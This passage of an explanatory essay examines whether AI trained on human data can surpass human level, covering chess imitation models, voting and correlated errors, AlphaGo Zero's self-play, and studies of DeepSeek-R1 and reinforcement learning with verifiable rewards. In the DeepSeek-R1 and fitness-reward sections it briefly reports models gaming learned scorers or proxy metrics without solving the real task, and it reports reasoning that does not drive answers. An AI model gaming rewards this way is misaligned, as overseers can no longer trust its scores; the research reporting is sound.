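This beats both writers at a temperature of 1, without a vote. The result is consistent with the earlier proof, which assumed that every source contributes equally on every question. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, sampling from the mixture can beat both only if, on average, each expert writes more on the questions where they are the better of the two.

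To test this, they divided the facts into 5,000 topics and had each expert know only 1% or 10% of all the facts. When there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about other topics. Real writers probably stick to what they know in many technical subjects, where few outsiders write anything, but less so in subjects such as nutrition, where nearly everyone has an opinion.

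Developers can also do some of the selection before training. In *Trust Functions* (2026), small language models supplied answers for training larger ones, and a filter kept the answers that seemed trustworthy. The researchers repeated this along a chain of models, from one with 0.6 billion weights to one with 14 billion. On strategy games, the last model did better than one trained on the same amount of correct data. However, the larger models had learned from their own pretraining as well as from their teachers' answers.

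The hardest way for a model to outdo the experts is to combine facts that different experts know. To name the award that a film's screenwriter received, for example, a model may need one expert's knowledge of who wrote the film and another's knowledge of the award. Abreu and colleagues trained a Llama model with a billion weights on individual facts from experts who made no mistakes, along with 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer. The model correctly answered 34% of the two-step questions that needed two experts. Always giving the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20%. Rewording the training paragraphs in several ways raised the model's score to 37%.

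The model could recall almost all of the individual facts but had trouble combining them. When it first wrote down the intermediate answer, such as the screenwriter's name, its score rose above 60%. The researchers point out that writing out the steps turns the problem back into choosing the right expert, since somebody in the data knew each step. They also acknowledge that none of the three routes covers discovering a skill that nobody in the data has.

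### When the voters make the same mistake

The experiment with 100 experts made their mistakes independent, but real people's mistakes are often correlated. When a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time, according to Anderson and colleagues. In the positions where it does, it gives that move the highest probability, so lowering the temperature would make it blunder more often.

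*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much shared errors weaken a vote. Suppose that each of N voters is right with probability p, and that ρ is the average correlation between two voters' being right. The variance of the share of correct votes is

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. If ρ is 0.2, 100 voters reduce the variance only as much as 100/(1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8 independent voters would, and even a million voters with that correlation would reduce it no more than five independent ones.

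Researchers can measure shared errors directly when the voters are language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This resembles the chess finding that stronger players' choices vary less.

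A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes alone don't show which models were right.

Voting works much better when mistakes lead to many different wrong answers. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a 17.9-percentage-point improvement on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, from having one model solve each problem several times and taking the most common final answer. Two faulty calculations seldom produce the same number, whereas a popular misconception about history or medicine leads many people to the same wrong answer.

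### Learning from stronger players

The chess results so far concern amateurs, and imitating stronger players has worked less well. Frisoni and colleagues trained ten copies of a small chess model to imitate ten grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen. They then combined the five strongest into one model that relies mainly on two of them at a time, which is close to choosing the right expert for each position. Against the lowest level of Stockfish, the combined model scored 69.7% of the points, compared with 65.6% for the best single imitator.

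However, a model lost as soon as it made an illegal move. When software blocked illegal moves, the combined model scored 78.1% and the best single imitator scored 79.0%, so most of the combined model's apparent advantage may have come from making fewer illegal moves. All the models were also far weaker than the grandmasters. Their opponent plays at a rating of about 1320, while the average rating in the grandmasters' games was 2817.

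Part of the explanation is that a game record contains the moves but not the calculation behind them. *Matilda* (2026) examined positions where the move that a model of human play rates most likely fails for a tactical reason. Players rated 2800 or more avoided the bad move 69% of the time, and those rated 3000 or more, 83%. These players appear to check a natural-looking move by working out what follows. A model that plays the most likely move immediately doesn't make this check unless it has learned to do something equivalent inside the network.

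Imitating fairly strong players can still produce a capable model. For *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a model with 210 million weights on 1.07 billion games between players rated 1800 and above. In 200-game matches, it beat every other public model Badanin tested that was also trained without rewards, preference tuning or search, including one with 13 times as many weights. It was rated 1837 against Stockfish, and a version trained further on players rated 2200 and above reached 1890. These two ratings are on Stockfish's own scale, not the Lichess scale, so we cannot tell from them whether either model outplayed the people it learned from.

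Badanin also cites a model of similar size, with 270 million weights, that reached 2895 on Lichess without searching ahead. It learned from Stockfish's evaluations of possible moves instead of from human games. A network of this kind can therefore play far above 1500, but this one remained well below Stockfish. The models that surpassed their sources had learned from weak players, whose mistakes were often inconsistent, so a vote could remove many of them.

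A rating of 1500 is also far below the best human play. On the usual scale, a player rated 1300 points below an opponent should score about one point in every 1,800 games. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Their result refutes the claim that a model trained by imitation can never outperform every individual it learned from, but in their account the winning move is always one that the players collectively favour already. Programs that surpassed the best humans at chess and Go found good moves by searching ahead, and some of them learned without human games.

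## AlphaGo Zero and learning without human games

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at Go, was initially trained to imitate human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was trained without human games and became much stronger. This difference is the best-known evidence that human data can limit a system, although a third program, AlphaGo Master, makes the evidence less clear.

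*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search through possible continuations. A policy network gave each move a probability, and a value network estimated who was winning. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts, much as a base model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then improved it, and the value network learned to predict the winners of games that the policy network played against itself.

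In March 2016, AlphaGo, which had first learned from human games, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its developers still wanted to do without those games because human knowledge may be "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable", as DeepMind (2017) wrote when announcing AlphaGo Zero.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used a single network that outputs, for any position, a probability p for each move and a value v between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win). Its weights start at random, so its first games are nonsense. Training then repeats four steps.

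1. The network looks at a position and proposes moves by giving each one a probability.
2. A tree search tests the proposals. It follows 1,600 lines of play, uses the network to judge the position at the end of each, and spends more of its effort on moves that are turning out well.
3. The program plays a move, giving preference to those the search tried most often. The network later learns to match the search's preferences.
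4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The network learns to bring its value for each position in the game closer to the actual result.

At each point in the search, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and c is a constant. The second part is large for moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried.

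Suppose there are two moves, c is 1, and the search has made 100 attempts. The network gave move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%. The search has tried A 90 times with an average value of 0.10, and B 10 times with an average value of 0.05. A then scores 0.10 + 0.8 × 10/91 ≈ 0.19, and B scores 0.05 + 0.2 × 10/11 ≈ 0.23, so the search tries B next. If B starts to lead to better positions, its average value rises and the search returns to it more often. By the end, it might have tried B 1,200 times out of 1,600. The network would then learn to give B a probability closer to 75%.

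The training score combines the two lessons:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, and π(a) is the share of the search's attempts that went to move a. (A small extra term discourages very large weights.) The second part is the same cross-entropy that language models minimise in pretraining. In the example it is 1.26 nats, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network matched the search.

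AlphaGo Zero's network therefore also learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search, which usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. As the network improves, so does the search that relies on it, which gives the network better moves to imitate. An exact copy still can't beat its source, as in the chess proof, but here the source keeps improving. The final scores of the games correct the network's bad judgements, which the search would otherwise reinforce.

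Over three days, the program played 4.9 million games against itself. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones, like a human beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. It found corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training.

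### The same network trained on human games

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. It ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while its opponent used 48. In a commentary quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh concluded that programs that learn by trial and error can greatly outperform programs built on human knowledge.

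The 100–0 score alone doesn't show that learning without human games made AlphaGo Zero stronger, because it also had a better network. Silver and colleagues estimated that a newer type of network added more than 600 rating points, and that merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. For a fairer comparison, they trained a second network with the same design to predict human moves in games from KGS, an online Go server.

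The human-trained network was better at predicting human moves. On a separate set of professional games, its first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. It also played better at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours and ended up much stronger. As with next-word prediction, being better at predicting people did not mean being better at the task itself.

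The self-taught network was better even at predicting who would win professional human games. Its mean squared error was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network. Calling every position even would have given an error of 0.25. The paper's table of errors shows the self-taught network ahead, although one sentence in the paper says the human-trained network was better. Part of the gap may come from the training settings, since the researchers gave game results a much lower weight when training on human data.

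The KGS games were also amateur games, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same network would have played after learning only from top professionals. A larger version of the self-taught network, trained for 40 days, matched the professionals' moves 51.3% of the time. The weaker three-day version matched them less often, so the self-taught network had not simply moved away from human play as it got stronger.

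AlphaGo Master used the same type of network, search and reinforcement learning as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games, and it used some hand-designed features of the board position. In January 2017 it won all 60 online games it played against top professionals.

| Program | Learned from human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 version | at the start | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | at the start | 3,739 |
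| AlphaGo Master | at the start | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | no | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | no | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating was 327 points higher than AlphaGo Master's, which implies an expected score of about 87%, and it won their match 89–11. Starting from human games may have made AlphaGo Master weaker, though its hand-designed features could also be responsible. Starting from human games clearly did not keep AlphaGo Master at human level.

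The evidence that AlphaGo Zero was superhuman is indirect. It beat programs that had beaten the best professionals one at a time. The last row of the table shows that without search, the network was slightly weaker than the 2015 AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion. Search added more than 2,100 points.

DeepMind then extended the approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi with AlphaZero. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaZero found fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play, and it kept improving with a bigger network, more games or more thinking time.

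### Which of these conditions hold for language

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but its developers built in the rules, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. Go also provided exact rules, a perfect simulator, a clear winner, and an opponent that improved as the player did. Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to games where nothing is hidden and one side's gain is the other's loss.

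Because the rules of Go are exact, AlphaGo Zero could work out the result of any move without playing it. A language model has the same advantage when it writes a proof in Lean or a program that a computer can run. Sutton makes this comparison in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview with him and his former student Khurram Javed. He says that we know how the moves work in Go, and that in mathematics Lean shows what state of the proof each step leads to. No such simulator exists for how a patient will respond to advice. A model could learn to predict the response, but a search using those predictions would choose advice that was wrongly predicted to work as readily as advice that would work.

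Sutton then said that the field had no examples of a system learning a model of its world and planning with it. This seems too strong, since his essay with Silver cites a 2019 system that played Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models that use abstractions the system discovered for itself.

Even in Go, the winner is not always clear. Human scoring is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries, so the developers trained AlphaGo Zero with a scoring rule that a program can apply to any final position. Programs can also check calculations, formal proofs and code that has good tests, but people can disagree about a eulogy or a negotiating strategy long after seeing the result.

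Self-play also keeps the difficulty matched to the player's skill. Two copies of the same player each win about half their games, so there is always something to learn from the result. A fixed list of mathematics problems doesn't adjust, so a weak model fails nearly all of them and a strong one solves nearly all of them, and either way the model learns little from the reward. Researchers have tried to fix this by having language models set their own problems, which a later section covers.

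Formal mathematics and much of programming therefore meet the first three conditions and may come close to meeting the fourth. Most other uses of language don't fully meet any of them.

### The argument for an era of experience

Silver and Sutton accept that game-playing systems never moved from simulations to open-ended problems. They say human data then helped overcome this difficulty, because text contains examples of an enormous variety of tasks, but that the field lost "an agent's ability to self-discover its own knowledge" as it gained breadth. To get past the ceiling, they propose that systems learn mainly from experience, meaning data they generate by interacting with their environment.

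They expect this experience to differ from current training. An agent would learn over months or years, not in separate short conversations. It would act through computers, instruments and robots as well as through text. It might reason in ways that don't resemble human language, and it would plan by predicting what its actions will do to the world.

The most important part of Silver and Sutton's proposal for the ceiling argument is that rewards would come from the consequences of an agent's actions. A person who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty gives what they call a grounded reward, whereas an expert who approves the recipe after reading it is judging in advance. People can therefore remain part of the process. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could state a goal such as getting fitter, and a neural network could turn it into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken,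 then adjust that reward if the user was dissatisfied.

This would avoid the limit set by the expert's opinion. But heart rate and step counts only stand in for health, whereas winning in Go is the goal itself, so an agent could improve these measurements without making anyone healthier. User feedback might catch this, as the essay proposes, but the method would then again depend partly on what people notice.

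Experience in the real world is also slow. AlphaGo Zero could finish about 19 games a second, while a fitness programme takes months to show results and a drug trial can take years. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this delay and suggest it may naturally limit how quickly AI can improve itself.

### Human data as a starting point

None of this shows that a system has to begin without human data. One reply to the ceiling argument is that reinforcement learning can move away from the starting point that pretraining provides. AlphaGo Master did this in Go. So did AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that Silver and Sutton use as an example of learning from experience. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest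 for school students.

The starting point matters more in language than in Go. Even two players who move at random will finish a game of Go, and one of them will win, so AlphaGo Zero had results to learn from at the start. A network with random weights that had to produce one particular ten-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 would succeed about once in 10^47 attempts, and until then a verifier would have nothing to reward. A base model that solves even one problem in a hundred produces enough correct answers for reinforcement learning to use. A developer could in principle start from random weights with tasks so short that random attempts sometimes succeed, but this is unnecessary if human text is available.

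Language also depends on human convention in a way that Go doesn't. A program can find the best move in a position without knowing how anyone has ever played, but it can't work out from first principles which city people call Canberra, or what a customer means by "soon". For such things, human data is a large part of what the system has to learn.

Sutton is less opposed to a human starting point than the argument's reputation suggests. He has long warned against building human knowledge into AI, most famously in *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay arguing that methods that use more computing power win in the end. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he says that prior knowledge and learning don't have to conflict in principle, although researchers attached to prior knowledge have tended to neglect learning. Javed says they can accept any amount of pretraining. Their main complaint is that developers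 then freeze the weights, so a model stops learning just as it starts meeting new situations.

A frozen model's inability to keep learning is a serious limitation, but it is separate from any ceiling imposed by imitating people. Such a model could be far better than any person at mathematics and still be unable to learn a new employer's habits. AlphaGo Zero did not need to update its weights during matches to play at a superhuman level.

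According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, Sutton went further in June 2026, arguing that generative AI is good at imitation but can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs. AlphaGo Zero couldn't reliably evaluate its own games at first, and learned to do so from scores that the rules supplied. A language model can learn from a proof checker in the same way, so Sutton's objection applies mainly where no such check exists. DeepSeek-R1 raises the question of whether this training adds abilities or only brings out those already in the base model.

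### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each started a company to pursue learning from experience. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, the largest first funding round in Europe. Four of the six people it later named as cofounders had worked with Silver at DeepMind. Adshead (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply the chips for what it calls "superlearners".

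Ineffable takes the stricter position on human data. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a post by one of the company's investors, describes Ineffable's approach as reinforcement learning with "no pre-training, no human data to shortcut the system". The post describes a hypothetical machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles and invents new branches of mathematics. If such a system worked outside games, it would show that superhuman ability in those fields doesn't require human data, but not that systems which start from human data must stop at human level. So far, the money and the chips are evidence only of investors' confidence.

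Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* traces its approach to their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is too large for any model to learn everything in advance. Their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarizes the planned design, in which every component would keep learning and the agent would keep forming new abstractions.

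The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes an early technical result from Oak Lab, published in a research post about learning from a stream of data in which some signals are predictable and others are noise. The standard training method adjusts all the weights after each error and so partly learns the noise. Sutton and Javed's algorithm, NetworkIDBD, learns which signals to credit, and in their tests it found the real pattern where the standard method failed. This addresses one obstacle to continual learning but is still far from producing an agent that outperforms people. In his interview, Sutton hoped to have a much better form of continual learning "in the next couple years", and Javed expected their early systems to perform worse than existing ones before they improved.

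## DeepSeek-R1 and whether reinforcement learning adds new ability

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its developers had first made an experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. R1-Zero learned from automatic checks of its answers, without any worked solutions by people, and became far better at mathematics. Researchers have argued ever since about whether this training teaches a model to solve problems that it couldn't solve before or only makes it do reliably what the base model already did occasionally.

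### Training on answers without worked solutions

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) justify leaving out human solutions with a reason close to the ceiling argument. They write that a model trained to copy human reasoning can do no better than its examples and won't explore better methods that people don't use. They add that written solutions often omit useful steps, such as going back to check a result.

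The developers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. They gave the model a short instruction to reason before answering, and software scored its answers using answer keys for mathematics and test cases for programming. The model earned a further reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places, but the software did not score the reasoning itself. The developers did not use another neural network to do the scoring, because a model in long training tends to find ways to get high scores from such a network without solving the problem.

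R1-Zero still drew on human knowledge through the problems, the answer keys and the base model, which was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including step-by-step reasoning. Guo and colleagues found that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero is therefore more like AlphaGo Master, which began with human games and improved through reinforcement learning, than like AlphaGo Zero.

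R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. At each step it wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Its scores and the length of its answers jumped at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

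R1-Zero easily beat the average AIME entrant, the human baseline for these scores. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, it reached the 80th percentile. These results put it above a typical contestant but don't show how it compares with the best. R1-Zero was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning. The developers therefore started DeepSeek-R1's training with thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning. A version trained on those examples scored 59.0% on AIME. After further training, much of it reinforcement learning, the finished model scored 79.8% and reached the 96th percentile on Codeforces.

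During training, R1-Zero increasingly stopped to reconsider its work, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Guo and colleagues present this as a strategy the model developed without being taught. But *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tracked similar wording in a different model and found that some of it appeared before reinforcement learning began. The base model had already picked up the habit from text, and reinforcement learning made it more common.

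### Scoring each answer against its group

R1-Zero's developers used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem. If r_i is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The software adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the training stable, it limits how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability. It also penalises the model for moving far from a reference copy of itself, which the developers replaced every 400 steps.

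Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of

(1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

and each wrong answer has

(0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

If only one answer is right, its advantage is about +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. But if all 16 are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. (Software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

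A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get at least one right answer in only 15% of groups of 16 attempts. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, this falls to 0.16%. The model therefore learns mostly from problems it can already solve occasionally, which is the main reason to doubt that this method can take it far beyond its starting point.

### What a model can solve in many attempts

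To find out what a base model can do occasionally, researchers let it try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1% and k at 256, this is 1 − 0.99^256 ≈ 92%. A model that nearly always fails a problem can therefore count as able to solve it. With p at 0.1%, pass@256 is only 23%. In practice, researchers draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c right ones, and calculate the chance that k answers picked from the n would include a right one:

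1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Training can raise pass@1, the ordinary accuracy, while lowering pass@256. For example, a test might have two problems. Algebra solves problem A and most of the training problems, but problem B needs a geometric construction that the model rarely tries.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 30% | 90% |
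| Problem B, one attempt | 1% | 0.01% |
| Average pass@1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 51% |

The same weights produce both kinds of solution, so rewarding algebra makes the model start with algebra on almost every problem. Training on problem B could correct this only when a group of answers includes the construction, and that becomes less likely as training continues. The model becomes much more accurate on average, but it practically loses the ability to solve problem B.

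### Where the base models overtake

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* For mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 family (7 to 32 billion weights) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion) to versions trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They used six sets of problems, from school arithmetic to AIME. They also made comparisons on three sets of programming problems and two sets of mathematics problems with pictures, where the starting models already had some post-training.

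With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better, in one case by nearly 30 percentage points. The base models improved faster with more attempts, and overtook the trained models once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine points with 128 attempts per problem. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

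In a separate experiment, the researchers followed a 7-billion-weight model through training on competition mathematics. These are its scores on problems from the same collection that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already available in the base models and that training only made it easier to sample. As further evidence, they showed that the base model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. Part of the loss at high k comes from the trained models giving less varied answers, but raising their temperature to restore the variety recovered only some of the loss.

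Their explanation is that a language model needs pretraining to earn any reward at all, but pretraining also keeps its attempts close to what it would have written anyway. Attempts that stray far from that usually come out as nonsense and earn nothing.

Other studies support parts of this account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model from before this training solved all 29. Much of the improvement from brief training was in how the model formatted its answers, although longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly kept only the simplest component of the changes that training had made to the weights. The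 resulting models often did about as well on test questions as fully trained ones. Ye and colleagues think this suggests that training mainly improves sampling, but a simple change to the weights could also have large effects on a long calculation.

The decline at high k is less universal than Yue and colleagues' summary suggests. One of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared, Reinforce++, finished slightly above the base model at pass@256 on all three sets of problems. On a 50-problem section of a programming benchmark, the trained model failed four problems that its starting model had solved, but solved one that its starting model had not. The largest model in the study had less than a twentieth as many weights as R1-Zero, and the 450-step run used roughly half a million sampled answers, while R1-Zero used 5.3 million. The study is good evidence about common training methods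 at small scale, but weaker evidence about the largest models.

A 7-billion-weight model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every k, because R1's reasoning contained methods that the smaller model would hardly ever have produced by itself. Here imitation extended a model's abilities further than reinforcement learning did, but only because there was a stronger model to imitate.

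### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts any right answer, however the model reached it. This matters a lot on AIME, where guessing numbers from 0 to 999 at random would get any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if both the chain of thought (CoT) and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so the researchers used a smaller reasoning model to grade each one several times, then checked some of its grades on the hardest problems themselves.

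The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure for the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, up to k = 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier sets, which the base model could solve properly within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics questions unlike those it was trained on.

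Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone could improve reasoning. Suppose that correct reasoning leads to a right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 30% of the time, and that a fifth of the model's attempts reason correctly. The average reward is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

and the standard deviation is about 0.49. On average, correct reasoning has an advantage of (0.9 − 0.42) / 0.49 ≈ +0.97 and faulty reasoning has (0.3 − 0.42) / 0.49 ≈ −0.24. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common, even though nothing checks it directly. The proof needs correct reasoning to succeed more often than faulty reasoning. Where a model has a shortcut that usually gives the right answer, training can reinforce the shortcut instead.

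Shortcuts seem to be common, at least in small models. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a model with 3 billion weights on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut its reasoning short at different points to see whether its answer changed. They also gave the reasoning, without the question, to a second model to see whether it could work out the answer. After training, the answer depended less on the reasoning for 19 of the 40 kinds of puzzle, and the reasoning was less informative to the second model for 17. Both measures improved reliably only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 percentage points. The results show that a rising score doesn't guarantee better reasoning. They don't contradict the AIME finding, because the study didn't test whether the reasoning was correct.

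Lucky guesses explain only part of what Yue and colleagues found. They removed AIME questions that the model could sometimes guess without any reasoning, and the base model still overtook the trained one on the 18 that remained. They also checked solutions to the hardest of these by hand. Of the six problems they could judge, the base model had at least one sound solution for five and the trained model for four. The base model also overtook the trained one in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. The evidence from programming is mixed, though, since Wen and colleagues cite a report on another model, AceReason-Nemotron, in which training improved pass@k for k up to 1,024.

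### Longer training and harder problems

Another reply is that these experiments stopped too early. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained models for longer. They suggested that earlier studies had often used a single subject, such as mathematics, and too few training steps for real exploration. According to Wen and colleagues, the longer training produced new patterns of reasoning but also some loss in pass@k.

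Training longer on the same problems can lower the share of problems a model solves when given many attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-weight model for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 on two harder tests barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

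They attribute the fall to how much weight each problem gets in training. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. If even one is right, a reasonable estimate of p is 1/8, which puts pass@256 within a trillionth of a percentage point of 100%. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it keeps narrowing the range of methods the model tries. By the end, problems that the model got right at least seven times out of eight accounted for 64% of the training weight, up from 16%.

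Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total can fall even when the model gains new problems. Some of these gains may be luck, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, and might have succeeded in the next 256.

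When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. The group-relative formula would give no signal on these problems, but they used a simpler rule that gave each wrong answer a reward of −1. Making failed approaches less likely leaves more probability for approaches the model hasn't tried. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. It gained less than half a point or nothing on the other three tests.

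Giving the model some help produced a larger gain. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method that repeats three stages.

1. The model attempts each training problem up to 256 times, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts it needs.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability, half of them just within reach and half just beyond it. The model learns to imitate these solutions.
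3. Ordinary group-relative training follows, on a range of problems hard enough to be useful but not so hard that every answer fails.

After three rounds, pass@256 for five models with 7 or 8 billion weights was on average 9.8 points higher than for their base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by half a point. Counting each model separately, the base models never solved 538 test problems. The trained models solved 226 of these, but failed on about 38 problems that the base models had solved.

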